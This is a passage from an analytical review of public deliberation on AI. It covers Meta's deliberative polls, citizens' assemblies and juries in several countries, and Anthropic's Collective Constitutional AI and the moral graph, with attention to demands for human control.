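Some of the 13-point rise in the last row comes from people who had no opinion at first. One in ten participants answered "don't know" to that question before the event, and hardly anyone did afterwards. Among those with an opinion, support rose from about 81% to 87%. The average rating also rose, from 7.9 to 8.6 out of 10, so the change isn't only due to people forming an opinion. But the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares participants with controls only before the event, so it's unclear how much of the rise was due to deliberation.

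Permission prompts were much less popular than direct command. This may be partly because the proposal was worded to say that the glasses would "interrupt my experience", and partly because the glasses must already be monitoring the surroundings before they can prompt for permission. Some participants did support glasses that turned on without a command in an emergency, or that continuously interpreted the surroundings for a disabled wearer, who would otherwise have to grant permission over and over.

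### Conditional delegation

Participants in all these polls were willing to hand tasks to AI on certain conditions, chiefly that they knew about it, could refuse, and could change the arrangement later. These conditions explain how enthusiasm and the demand for control can rise together, since a person who expects to approve each payment has less reason to fear an agent that makes payments. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, reports a similar preference in an ordinary survey, where respondents favoured agents that ask first even if they are slower.

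Participants could also lose their enthusiasm if conditions such as the approval step were removed. None of the polls tested this by removing that step and asking participants again how they felt about AI in general, so a company can't infer from the rise in optimism that people would accept agents that act without asking.

The poll on glasses offers limited evidence on whether people want approval only because today's agents make mistakes. Its organisers asked participants about the same three arrangements again for a future ten years away in which AI glasses are common. Many participants expected the technology to work much better on its own by then, but 82.6% still wanted the wearer to direct each capture, close to the 85.5% for the present. Participants mentioned personal autonomy, which better technology would not replace, and privacy, which it might protect. Support for permission prompts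 was 46.9% for the present and 40.5% for the future, though the difference could be due to chance.

Optimism among Americans fell more between the 2023 and 2025 polls than it rose during either one. In 2025, 38.2% of American participants saw a positive impact on their lives before deliberating and 47.2% did afterwards, which was still below the 49.8% recorded before deliberation in 2023. Demand for user control was strong in both years, so it seems more stable than optimism.

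All of this evidence concerns single actions and settings. The organisers did not ask participants how powerful the next model should be, which jobs companies should give to agents, or how a country should fund itself once agents do most of the work. A participant who gave every consent proposal the highest rating might either welcome or be horrified by a world like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

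Meta nevertheless draws a broader conclusion from the 2024 poll, writing that people in the five countries support "a vision for personalized AI" and then mentioning "personal superintelligence on the horizon". The participants had discussed memory settings and clarifying questions. Their approval of an agent that remembers a user's favourite airline does not show that they would approve of a plan to build machines more capable than any human.

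The company polls came closest to addressing public authority when they asked who should decide how people may use AI glasses. After deliberating, 67.9% of participants favoured letting people decide for themselves in public places based on social norms, compared with 38.9% for governments, 23.9% for companies and 19.6% for the AI assistant. Participants rated each option separately, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Support for no rules fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. At work and at school, 80.4% wanted the workplace or school to decide, up from 62.7%.

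Who people wanted in control thus varied from place to place, but few anywhere wanted it to be the AI. Participants' lack of enthusiasm for government rules on glasses doesn't show that they would oppose government review of the most capable AI models. They doubted that officials could enforce rules about what someone does with glasses in the street, and that doubt applies much less to a handful of companies with large data centers.

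### Company sponsorship

Meta selected the countries for the 2023 poll, all four of which have many Meta users. It also sets the agenda for its forums. The guiding question in 2023 was which principles should guide generative AI's "engagement with users", and in 2024 it was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". The 2025 forum asked where users see the most value in agents. Each question assumes that companies will build the product and people will use it. A participant who thought Meta shouldn't make AI agents, or that a regulator should decide when they were ready, had no obvious way to record that opinion.

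One proposal in the 2023 poll came close to a refusal. It said that chatbots should give standardised answers that don't rely on personal data or online activity, and 64.6% of American participants supported it after deliberation. But 70.6% supported the use of online activity with permission. The two figures add up to 135.2%, so at least 35% of participants must have supported both proposals. They may have wanted standardised answers by default and personalisation for those who ask for it, which would be consistent. They may also just have liked the sound of both proposals. Asking them to choose between the two would have been more informative, but a sponsor whose products depend on personal data has little reason to do so.

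The Lab's own interests are also relevant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, the page for a July 2026 symposium, invited papers on "strategies to address challenges and obstacles for AI adoption". Under that description, a considered decision not to use AI would count as an obstacle. In the poll on glasses, 20% of American participants agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, which is a lot for a process meant to be neutral.

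The organisers answer that outsiders check the process. In 2023 an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the panel experts. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American digital-rights group) and academics from two Indian institutions. James Fishkin, who directs the Lab, stresses that panels of "competing experts" answered participants' questions. These safeguards work better against slanted information than against a slanted agenda, because a reviewer can ensure that the case against each proposal is fair without adding proposals the sponsor left out.

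A better reply is that Meta published the results, including findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet. Deliberation turned people against the undisclosed use of their conversations, and only 15.2% of Americans thought companies should decide how people use AI glasses in private. Broxmeyer (2024) writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta released the results because other companies, researchers and governments can benefit from them. Kris Rose of Meta told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to such input was "very real".

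After outside criticism, the organisers promised to disclose more about how Meta uses the results, report back to participants, and support independent research on the data. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban use the 2023 data to examine which groups became more optimistic.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits participants with shaping notifications to users, a more neutral default style for its agents, and its approach to chatbot memory. On memory, it cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it. That fairly describes the 74% to 84% who agreed. But deliberation did not increase support for this proposal outside Spain, and the proposal that gained support in three countries also let users see and delete their history. Although Meta mentions user controls elsewhere on the page,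 its sentence about memory gives a weaker condition than the one participants liked best.

Sponsorship probably affects the two main findings differently. Companies that sell AI want people to be enthusiastic about it, so the rise in optimism calls for more suspicion than the demand for consent. Meeting that demand makes products slower and data harder to collect, but companies may still have reasons to welcome it. Permission prompts cost them less than a licensing regime would, and a poll in which the public asks for better settings can help them argue that better settings are enough. The polls are fairly good evidence that people want consent and approval, but they can't show that people want only that.

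### Who stayed and who dropped out

The strength of the 2023 design is that everyone in both groups had expressed interest in the discussions, but dropout weakened it. Of those invited to the event, 38.9% took part, while 73.8% of the controls completed the final questionnaire. A weekend of discussion takes much more time and effort than a second questionnaire, so the participants were probably more interested in the subject, or had more free time, than the controls.

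If the two groups were alike when the organisers assigned them, about 39% of the controls would have attended if invited. Since 73.8% of the controls finished the questionnaire, at least roughly 35% of all controls finished it but would not have attended. They make up nearly half of the controls in the final comparison, even if every control who would have attended finished the questionnaire.

Researchers usually deal with this by comparing everyone they invited, including those who didn't attend, with the whole control group. That was impossible here because the organisers sent the final questionnaire only to invitees who had attended. Instead, they weighted both groups by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this weighting can't correct for a difference in curiosity about AI.

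Chang and colleagues reply that participants and controls held similar opinions at the start. This is true of the United States, Spain and Brazil, where the groups differed significantly on one, two and three proposals respectively. In Germany they differed significantly on 13 of 36. Participants there were warier than controls, for example, of letting chatbots use people's online activity (4.0 against 5.0 out of 10). Difference-in-differences subtracts such gaps but assumes that, without deliberation, opinions in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

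The largest German effect shows how that assumption can fail. It concerned whether chatbots should take their information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. Participants' ratings rose by 0.48 points and the controls' fell by 0.53, for a total effect of 1.01, so more than half of the effect attributed to deliberation came from people who did not deliberate. The controls had started higher, at 6.0 against the participants' 5.3, and both groups finished between those figures, which could happen if part of the starting gap was due to chance. The American finding on the undisclosed use of past conversations is less vulnerable to this problem, because the two groups started almost level, at 5.11 and 5.14.

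## Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries on AI

Participants in the company polls rated proposals that other people had written. Members of a citizens' assembly or jury write their own, so they can ask for things that no sponsor would have put on a questionnaire. In Switzerland, Belgium and Ireland, members wrote that AI should not take over from people. An Australian jury on nearly the same subject as the Irish one did not ask for this, and most British jurors accepted medical AI that could not give reasons for its decisions.

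### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025 the AI Center of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland, asking them to fill in a questionnaire about AI and say whether they would spend four days discussing it. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing. A weighted lottery then picked 40 of them so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political leaning.

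On the first day, members heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, and talked with two members of the national parliament. After more expert talks on the second day, they listed the issues that mattered most to them, in eight clusters. They cut these to five on the third day and set objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals, voted on which to keep, and edited the wording together on a large screen. The organisers count 20 proposals, though the published list has 19.

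The clearest statement on human control is in the preamble, under the words "AI, good servant, bad master". There, members oppose AI making decisions in their place and call for limits on how much AI systems can decide on their own. They also want everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI.

None of the proposals puts the first of these demands into practice. Members proposed a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit whether AI is used ethically, and a right for authors to keep their work away from AI, but no rule requiring a person to make or check any decision. The EPFL AI Center's web page *Citizen's Assembly on AI* nevertheless describes the proposals as centred partly on "meaningful human control", which fits the preamble much better. The difference matters because members approved the exact wording of the proposals, whereas the preamble summarises spontaneous remarks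 from the end of the event. The organisers' report gives no vote counts for either, so we don't know how many members would have supported a binding rule.

Members proposed more public money for sports clubs, scouts, theatres and similar activities, so that people would keep meeting in person and not drift into an "all-AI" world.

The assembly agreed with the earlier survey on public authority over AI (level three). Among survey respondents, 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly, and the assembly proposed a new office and new legislation. The two differed on work and on uncontrolled AI. When survey respondents picked their top priorities for AI policy, preventing unemployment and supporting workers received only 9% of the choices, but the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work, including a proposed tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. According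 to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 40% of respondents put preventing uncontrolled AI among their top priorities, but none of the assembly's proposals deals with it directly. Members may have thought Switzerland could do little about it, or the experts may have spent little time on it.

The survey did not ask whether AI should make decisions in people's place, so members raised that point themselves.

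EPFL, the host, had an interest in one of the proposals. Members asked for lasting public funding for AI research, and their examples included EPFL itself and Apertus, a language model it helped to build. Salathé had spoken to them on both of the first two days. In the exit questionnaire, members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently didn't feel pushed, although people often don't notice when a host's outlook has shaped a discussion.

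### The Belgian panel

Belgium's foreign ministry convened a citizens' panel on AI during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 people by lot. Only three dropped out over the three weekends. The participants had to give their view of how AI should develop in Europe, name its risks and opportunities, and say what European politicians and companies should concentrate on for the next five years.

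The panel devoted one of its nine key messages to keeping a "human in the loop", which means involving a person in a decision that an AI system helps to make. Members wrote that people should "not only have the last word" but "must be involved throughout the process to explain or intervene". They gave medical diagnoses and loan decisions as examples. This goes further than the right of appeal in Colorado's 2024 law, which brought in a human only after someone had complained.

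For medicine, the panel wrote that "it is better for humans to make the final decision" because people can be held accountable. Members didn't claim that doctors make fewer mistakes. In their chapter on research, they described AI as tireless and less prone to error, and some thought AI could correct for doctors who work only with certain drug companies.

The panel was less strict about defence. Members insisted that humans must bear the ultimate responsibility in war, but also wrote, "We can accept the idea of a decision by a machine", provided that people controlled the data going into it. They hoped that AI would hit targets more accurately and, because it lacks emotions, might sometimes decide to stay out of a conflict. Surprisingly, they allowed a machine more freedom in war than in a hospital, perhaps because they regarded emotion as a danger in war but valued the relationship between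 doctor and patient in medicine.

Members approved every key message almost unanimously. The only recorded abstention on the human-in-the-loop message came from a member who agreed with it but felt he hadn't had enough chance to join the debate.

Members also rated several statements from 1 to 5 at the start and end of the panel. Average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and agreement that its development was worrying fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers had no control group, and the panel began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications, which may have impressed people. Whatever caused the rise in trust, members still wanted a human in the loop, so here, as in the company polls, the demand for control doesn't seem to be simply a form of distrust.

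The panel also came closer than any other exercise here to discussing humanity's control over its long-run future (level four). Members asked how governments would pay for social security once AI did more of the work, and warned that a few companies' monopoly over AI could endanger democracy. Kulveit and colleagues discuss the same change in public finances, but they fear that a state living on AI profits would stop needing its citizens, whereas the Belgian panel feared that the state would run out of money. The panel's members said they had not reached a full view on this and proposed a separate citizens' panel about it.

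France consulted far more people in 2025, but through online voting on statements rather than an assembly. The results page for *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025) ("How can AI improve the lives of the French while limiting the risks?") lists 33,922 participants, 1,025 proposals and 102,236 votes, or about three votes per participant. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The recommendation does not commit the government to hold one.

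### British jurors and the price of an explanation

In February 2019, two British citizens' juries, with 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions if this made them less accurate (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). The jurors had to weigh a trade-off, whereas people can easily ask for a human in the loop when it appears to have no drawbacks.

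The organisers recruited mainly through a job website and paid each juror £500. They also considered how comfortable applicants were with the idea that "more decisions can be fully automated without human intervention required" when choosing jurors. Of the 36 jurors, 23 (64%) were uncomfortable with it, the same share as in a national survey. Few mini-publics use this kind of check to avoid recruiting too many people who already worry about AI.

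Jurors considered four cases: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and making a criminal justice decision that depended on the risk of reoffending. In each, they chose between three automated systems. System A could show all of its reasoning but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how. System C, which used deep learning, was more accurate than the expert but could not explain its decisions. The table gives the number of jurors who chose each system.

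| | Stroke | Kidney | Hiring | Criminal justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: full explanation, least accurate | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: no explanation, most accurate | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Said an explanation was very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

In the medical cases, jurors reasoned that a correct diagnosis or a good kidney match saves lives, and that patients rarely ask how a doctor reached a diagnosis. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. In hiring, jurors doubted that there was a single best candidate, so a small gain in accuracy meant little to them, while an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. They debated the criminal justice case most passionately. Some doubted that AI could do the task without human involvement,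 and one wanted police officers to be able to take remorse into account.

The organisers did not ask jurors whether a human should make the decision, but an explanation affects what a human reviewer can do. A doctor who must approve the output of system C can't check its reasoning, and since the system is right more often than she is, she has little basis for overruling it. Jurors worried that doctors would rely on the system and lose their skills, but most voted for it anyway. Their votes suggest that people will accept much weaker human review (level two) in medicine if they believe patients will do better.

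In criminal justice, 15 of the 36 preferred a system less accurate than a human expert because it could explain its decisions. This fits the Norwegian poll, in which participants were most reluctant about AI in parole decisions, and an earlier British jury organised by the RSA, a social policy charity. The RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports that the jury asked for a human in the loop in criminal justice, particularly in decisions to stop and search people. In health care the jury worried most that AI lacks empathy, and in hiring it wanted an outside body to audit employers.

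The size of the British preference for accuracy is less certain than the votes suggest. The organisers made up the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, and jurors had to accept that system C was better, whereas a real patient would have to rely on the word of a company or a hospital. The witnesses also differed between cases, as van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge. In the medical cases jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two they heard from people who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or a former prisoner. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, helped to commission the juries and also acknowledged limitations when it drew on them for its guidance (ICO, 2019). McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalyses the juries'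 findings as a case of ambivalence and argues that they might have been different.

The hiring case shows how much a result can depend on who serves on the jury. The two juries had the same programme, materials and facilitators, but the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, with six votes each, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. The Coventry jury alone would have suggested a clear public preference for system B.

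### Health juries in Ireland and Australia

The British juries considered one property of AI systems. Two later juries considered AI in health care as a whole and reached different positions on human control.

The Irish jury met from September to December 2024, for six online sessions and a weekend in person. *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that the organiser, a platform for patient groups, scientists and industry, asked 24 people whether Ireland should use more AI in health care. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, their 25 recommendations rested on the belief that AI "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them". They also wanted a statutory regulator that could issue licences and impose penalties, and a separate commissioner to handle complaints.

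A recommendation passed if at least 80% of jurors said they could "love", "like" or "live with" it. This rule makes agreement easier, but it counts a juror who merely tolerated a recommendation the same as one who strongly supported it. iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), an account from one juror's employer, says the jury also produced a minority report, so the final text did not satisfy everyone.

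The Australian jury met for 18 days in March and April 2023, mostly online. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 30 jurors considered under what circumstances, "if any", health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. They wrote 15 recommendations, 13 of them with unanimous support.

None of the 15 recommendations requires a human to make the final decision. Jurors asked instead that an AI system "perform equal to or better than current standard health care practice", that health services keep monitoring it, and that patients be free to refuse it. They wanted a national charter for AI in health care, managed by an independent board. They also called access to AI in health care a universal right, and they discussed the harm to patients who might miss out on useful AI because they distrusted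 it.

The jurors can't have overlooked that AI might work alone. The background to their question in the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* mentions that AI can sometimes find disease "without help from healthcare workers". They also discussed the loss of human contact and the danger of clinicians trusting AI too readily. An explicit question would have shown whether they took it for granted that a doctor would remain in charge, and so saw no need to write it down, or cared more about results.

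The contrast may not reflect national character. Groups of 24 and 30 people could easily differ by chance, as the juries in Manchester and Coventry did, and a few articulate members can decide which sentence becomes the motto of a jury's report.

### The question that Brussels jurors could not ask

Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel recruited Brussels residents for another jury and asked them to set principles and limits for an imaginary AI system (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026, *Deliberating the algorithmic future*). The system would decide which households got power in a brownout, when there isn't enough electricity for everyone. Before the event, the researchers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all.

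One juror complained in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary, [or] desirable to use". Pop Stefanija and Heyman publish the complaint and agree with much of it, but explain that they were part of a research project on AI and so needed a narrower focus. They also describe other choices that limited the debate. The two expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar, and neither came from the local groups that share energy. Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would decide, but nobody could tell them because the system did not exist. Of the 20 people selected, 14 came to the first session and nine to the last.

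Two of the jury's seven principles bear on human control: the system must not cut anyone off "without validation of the situation", and it must take users' objections into account. The first doesn't specify that a person should do the validating. In one exercise, jurors had to choose which of two invented households would keep its electricity, and they argued about solidarity and vulnerability. The researchers inferred from the discussion that some dilemmas may be too complex for AI to resolve, but this idea doesn't appear in any of the seven principles.

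Pop Stefanija and Heyman still see merit in the jury because people without technical training learned enough to discuss a complicated system, drew on their own circumstances, and considered the technology before anyone had built it, when it would be easy to change. But they admit that the final list looked much like the general principles that experts write without consulting anyone.

The restriction let jurors choose how the system should behave, but not whether a city should hand over such decisions in the first place. An organiser could defend this, since juries need a manageable question and it is useful to know what safeguards people would want if a system were coming anyway. But the seven principles then apply only under that condition, and they are not evidence that Brussels residents consent to AI that rations electricity.

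A milder version of the same problem affects other exercises. The British jurors had a question only about explanations, which presupposed that AI would make the decisions. The Belgian panel considered how AI should develop in Europe, and one member declares in the poem that opens the panel's text that a world without AI is gone. But the Australian jurors had an explicit chance to say no, because their question included the words "if any". According to Carter and colleagues, the earlier British jury's question included them too. Neither jury rejected AI. This suggests that a loaded question is not the main reason juries tend to accept AI with conditions, at least in medicine and public services. For the Brussels system, where the case for using AI at all was weaker, the open question might well have produced a different answer.

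### Comparing the recommendations

| Exercise | Human involvement in decisions | Public authority over AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | Limits on autonomous decisions, in the preamble only | Federal office, legislation, independent audits |
| Belgium | People involved throughout; a doctor makes the final decision | Global agreements; possible EU power to remove systems from the market |
| Ireland | AI alongside humans, never replacing them | Regulator and commissioner for health care |
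| Australia | Patients may refuse AI; no rule on who decides | Charter and independent board for health care |
| Britain, 2019 | Most accept unexplained systems in medicine, few in criminal justice | Outside the question |
| Brussels | No disconnection without validation; objections count | Auditable algorithms; whether to use AI was off the agenda |

All four groups that were free to discuss public authority over AI asked for a new institution or stronger rules. They agreed much less on human involvement in individual decisions. This may be partly because a regulator has no visible drawback for members, whereas a human decision-maker can make decisions slower or less accurate.

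Members gave several reasons for wanting people involved, and better technology would weaken some more than others. It would weaken the fear of error most, since that fear disappears if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. British jurors suspected that hiring and justice systems would learn bias from prejudiced data, but some expected the same systems to be fairer than prejudiced humans. Better technology would do less to resolve concerns about accountability. The Belgians wanted someone to answer for a wrong diagnosis, and British jurors asked who would answer for fatal mistakes, though a law making hospitals or manufacturers liable might satisfy many of them. The Swiss assembly used the word "dignity" only for people who lose their jobs or see their role change because of AI.

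Of the reasons for keeping people involved, the wish for human contact would best survive an improvement in AI. The Belgian panel attributed its whole concern about the human in the loop to a fear of losing that contact. But a wish for contact is not quite a wish for control. British jurors who were happy for system C to allocate kidneys still thought that a doctor should tell the patient and answer questions. That arrangement provides human contact but leaves the decision to the machine, so it would not satisfy someone who wanted people to be in charge.

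No jury voted directly on whether humans should decide even where AI decides better. The Belgian panel came closest to saying yes, because it described AI as less prone to error and still wanted a doctor to make the final decision. Neither the Irish "never" nor the Swiss preamble makes an exception for superior AI, but it isn't clear that members of either group had considered that case. The Australian standard suggests the opposite, since it depends on how well a system performs. In the British medical cases, jurors who knew that system C would outperform human experts chose it over the two alternatives by 64 votes to eight, but in criminal justice they rejected it by 28 votes to eight. All three options were machines, so the votes can't show how many jurors would have preferred a less accurate human.

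### What the discussions changed

The Belgian panel's final text can't show how three weekends of discussion affected the demand for a human in the loop. Members may have arrived with that demand or been persuaded of it during the discussion. Many may instead have wanted to keep AI out of medicine altogether until the discussion persuaded them that a doctor using AI would be acceptable, in which case deliberation weakened the demand for human control.

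The text also cannot show where an idea came from. Members heard a presentation on the EU's AI Act, which already contains rules on human oversight, and "human in the loop" is an expert's phrase. They may have arrived with a worry and adopted an expert's solution to it, or they may have picked up both the worry and the solution from the experts. Some may just have gone along with the group.

The organisers of three of these exercises could have found out more. The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire twice, but it did not ask who should decide. In Britain, jurors answered a directly relevant question, about decisions "without human intervention", before they were selected, but van der Veer and colleagues report no later answers to it. We therefore know that most jurors were uneasy about full automation and that most later chose a system that gave no explanations for medicine,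 but not whether they had become less uneasy.

Of all the organisers, the Swiss were best placed to include a control group. Members of their assembly reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, and the organisers call the shift statistically significant. They also had the names of 137 people who had completed the first questionnaire and volunteered for all four days but had not taken part in the assembly. For little more than the cost of postage, the organisers could have sent these volunteers a second questionnaire and used them as a control group. They could also have added a question to both rounds about whether AI should make decisions in people's place.

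## Constitutions for AI models written from public input

A citizens' assembly sends its recommendations to a public authority, which may ignore them. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used public input more directly. They asked about a thousand Americans for rules and trained a chatbot on the result. The rules formed an AI constitution, a written list of principles that a company uses to train or guide a model. Some participants wrote that AI must never rule people, although the organisers had asked only for chatbot rules.

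### From statements to a trained model

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because others had sent in spam and off-topic remarks during trial runs. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so this filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

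Participants opened a web page with the request "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The organisers had seeded it with 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants voted on statements with the Polis software, and after 30 votes they could add their own. Together they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The organisers give an average of 34 votes per person, but 34 is the average number of votes per statement.) CIP, the moderator, removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible. That left 275 statements, so the average participant voted on no more than about one in seven of them.

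Polis sorted the voters into two groups, A and B. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of group A that agreed with it by the share of group B:

score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

If 95% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If everyone in one group agrees but only 30% of the other does, it scores 0.30, however large the first group is. This protects a minority from being outvoted. The researchers had counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, and they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. The resulting cutoff was 0.723, roughly the score of a statement that 85% of each group supports.

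Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, and the two shared about half their ideas.

To train a model on a constitution, developers have it write two answers to a prompt. Another model picks the one that better fits a principle in the constitution, and training makes such answers more likely. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and language, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But no test measured how closely a model followed its constitution, and none concerned human control.

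### What participants wrote about control

When the researchers merged similar statements, they put nine under the heading "Humans > AI". One, which opposed AI that might threaten humanity, was a seed statement, and participants had apparently written the other eight. Three were different ways of saying that AI should not control or rule people, and others called for AI to respect human autonomy and to be people's helper. The nine statements became five of the 75 principles.

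Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* contains both constitutions. These are the principles that bear most directly on control:

| Subject | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is in charge | "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" | "flexible and only prefers humans to be in control" |
| Obedience | No principle | "a preference for being obedient and less selfish" |
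| Power of AI | "AI is being used as a tool" | "less of a desire for any kind of power and control" |
| People's own judgment | "most respects human autonomy"; "look to other sources" | Respect for freedom of thought and opinion |
| Survival | "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity" | "less existentially risky for the human race" |

Neither list shows how many people supported each principle, but the cutoff implies a minimum. A statement could reach the 0.723 cutoff only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it, and the share in one group had to be higher if the other was not unanimous. Support for the principle against ruling humans was therefore broad, at least among people who had heard of generative AI.

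Control is still a minor subject in the public constitution. Most of its principles concern honesty, balance, politeness and harm, and it covers power and obedience less than the company's constitution does. This is probably because Anthropic's staff had spent years thinking about AI systems that might seek power, while participants were picturing a chatbot that answers questions.

Of the two published examples of statements that split the groups, one put the common good before individual preferences, and the other put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither was about control. Statements that got little support from anyone included "AI should not give advice" and "AI should have emotion". Participants seem to have been happy for AI to advise people, as long as it didn't lead them.

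The public constitution has no principle on whether an AI agent should get approval before acting, whether a person should review decisions about people, or whether a government should license AI models. This tells us very little about what participants wanted, because they were responding to a request for chatbot rules and moderators removed statements that didn't fit it. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, one removed statement would have kept AI away from people with a criminal record. Moderators might well have removed a proposal for government review of new models too. In an ordinary survey in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans directly about government, and 71% wanted it involved in the development and regulation of AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

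The absence of obedience is more informative, because participants had a chance to vote for it. One of the seed statements was "The AI should be obedient to the user", and nothing like it appears among the 75 principles, so it presumably missed the cutoff. Participants may have worried about users who want to do harm. Under other principles, the chatbot should refuse to help with unlawful acts and be a helper "to all human beings", which is different from doing whatever the current user says. But the statement could have missed the cutoff even if most people supported it. If 80% of each group had supported it, its score would have been 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, which is below the cutoff.

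Rewording also changed what some statements were about. A participant who wrote "AI should never control humans" may have been thinking of automated bosses, autonomous weapons or the distant future. The resulting principle is a rule for choosing between two pieces of text, with preference for the one "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". A chatbot could follow it by avoiding a bossy tone, even if a government used the same model to decide parole cases. Anthropic also trained both models on the same set of prompts, which it calls "likely a mistake", because some of the public principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

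One answer from the public model showed a small sign of deference to humans. When the researchers asked whether climate change was real, it answered that the scientific consensus overwhelmingly says so, and added that determining the truth was "up to human scientists and citizens". The model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to make any judgment. A single answer is weak evidence, especially as the public model stated without qualification that the moon landings were real.

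### The moral graph

A vote on a sentence doesn't show why people agree with it, or whether they would still agree after learning more. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that Collective Constitutional AI produced agreement on comments such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which voters could interpret differently. Their alternative, the moral graph, records people's values and which ones participants consider wiser than others.

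They define a value as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and cares about for its own sake. If you are picking a restaurant for dinner with a close friend, needing it to be open is only a practical matter, but wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately reflects a value. Value A is wiser than value B in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B. This might be because A makes clear what really mattered about B, or because A balances B against other important things.

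In the trial, 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do; in the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework; and in the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If they answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It summarized their answers in a short "values card", which they could correct.

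One card for the homework question, "Inspiring Discipline", listed things for ChatGPT to look for: role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. Another, "Igniting Curiosity", listed signs of real interest and chances to guide someone towards their passions. GPT-4 wrote a story about a person who moves from discipline to curiosity. The person realises that they had wanted discipline for the sake of achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be a more powerful way to reach those goals. Participants read the story and said whether the person had become wiser. Most said yes, so the researchers drew an arrow from discipline to curiosity. They drew no arrow between curiosity and a third value, a healthy family environment, because someone who moves between those has only started to care about something else.

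The finished graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting point, so participants' judgments were mostly consistent with one another. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process and 70.3% said they learned something about other people's values.

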